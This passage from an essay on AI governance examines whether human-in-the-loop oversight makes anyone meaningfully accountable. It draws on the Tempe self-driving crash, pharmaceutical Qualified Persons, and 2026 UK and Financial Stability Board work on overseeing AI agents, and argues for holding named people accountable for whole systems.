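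The driver was at fault, so the example shows that Elish's argument holds even when the operator is not innocent. Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and boredom in such work is easy to foresee. Blaming only the driver gives the people who designed that job little reason to change it.

The AI Act could add to this problem. Once a company has trained an overseer and provided a stop button, it can respond to an accident by blaming the overseer for not pressing the button. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against such scapegoating. It distinguishes between setups in which a person only monitors a system, makes one decision at the end, or works closely with the system throughout. It argues that the law should consider how much the person can achieve in each setup.

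Companies can also push blame onto other companies. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. A small clinic might accept liability for software it cannot inspect, then expect a radiologist to answer for its errors.

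### What a named person can still provide

Supporters of having a named person certify medicines can reply that this makes someone accountable to patients, even if a machine would have certified the same batch. If a contaminated medicine reaches patients, investigators know who certified it and can ask which records that person examined, whom they relied on and why they thought the reliance was justified. The person owes patients an explanation and can lose their position if it is bad. In a large company without such a person, each department can truthfully say that another one made the decision.

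This is the answerability that Ryan and colleagues describe. It is a real benefit, but only if the person could have acted differently. Crick argues that reviewers need permission to act on their own judgment and the practical power to do so in the time available. He also cites two conditions for meaningful human control proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons ("tracking"), and its behaviour must be traceable to somebody who understands their role and can bear responsibility ("tracing"). A signature can satisfy the tracing condition even when the system fails the tracking condition. In Tempe, the crash was easy to trace to the driver, but the car did not respond to the most obvious human reason to brake.

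How fair it is to hold an overseer responsible depends heavily on how much time they had. A Qualified Person can hold a batch for a week while somebody investigates a strange reading, so it is fair to ask afterwards why they didn't. It is much less fair to ask that of someone who had five seconds to act. For fast systems, whoever decided to install the system and chose its safeguards should probably be held responsible, because they had months to consider those choices.

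Green can also be challenged on the evidence, because most of the experiments he could draw on tested people with little control over how they received the machine's advice. In German breast screening, warnings shown only after radiologists had made their own assessment helped them find cancers they had first missed. Oversight can therefore work when it is designed well. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence and does not claim that none will ever exist. The question is then who should provide that evidence, and for systems that can kill people it seems reasonable to ask the company that wants to rely on the overseer.

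Experiments suggest that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result, but only under some kinds of accountability. Naming a responsible person may also fail to settle who should be held accountable, as the prosecution of engineers and managers in Brazil shows. Being accountable doesn't make a person independent either. A manufacturer pays its Qualified Person, who may find it hard to refuse a batch when the company is short of money.

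### From approving cases to answering for systems

British and international officials moved somewhat closer to these critics' position in 2026. The Joint Committee's report, published on 14 September, concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick explains that the committee thought a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. This standard concerns the reviewer's thinking, which is difficult for others to verify. Requiring reviewers to record their own view before they see the system's output would provide some evidence, although participants in the heart-sound experiment did that and then often abandoned their correct answers.

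The committee wants better review of individual decisions. Financial officials have gone further and questioned whether people can review them all. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed AI agents that trade and make payments in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by such agents was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability might be needed. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of its expert group had already noted in February that keeping a human in the loop might become increasingly strained. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates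 the work of national financial authorities, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

For example, if a hypothetical bank's agents took a million actions a day and a person needed 30 seconds to review each one, the bank would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, all doing repetitive work and rarely finding anything wrong. A drug factory that released ten batches a week could give each one half a day of an expert's time.

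The FSB's June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes several methods of human oversight that financial institutions can choose from. Having a person approve every decision may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. In other cases, people might intervene only when the AI has low confidence, or they might set limits on what an agent may do and keep a "kill switch". Machines may sometimes do most of the monitoring, but institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

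The report lists voluntary practices, and the FSB may change it after consultation. Its most useful advice is about checking the overseers. It suggests that institutions examine whether people approve all of an agent's recommendations without modification, and that they reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. A reviewer who approves 5,000 outputs in a row may be supervising an excellent system or not reading anything. The approval rate alone cannot distinguish the two, so an institution would need to add cases with known errors.

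Regulators can still hold a named person accountable for a whole system. British banking rules already require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control the areas they run. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for days or weeks. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly managed the supplier responsible for the move. Abarca had not approved any of the failed transactions, but he had the time and authority to make sure the supplier was properly managed.

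This approach needs more care in safety work than in finance. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment or compensate the customer, but nobody can undo a methane explosion. A kill switch helps less when the harm happens within seconds or when stopping the machine is dangerous. Because serious accidents are rare, the person accountable for a dam or a mine could run it badly for years before anyone had reason to ask for an explanation. A safety regulator that stopped requiring approval of each reading would therefore need to question that person regularly, even when nothing had gone wrong.
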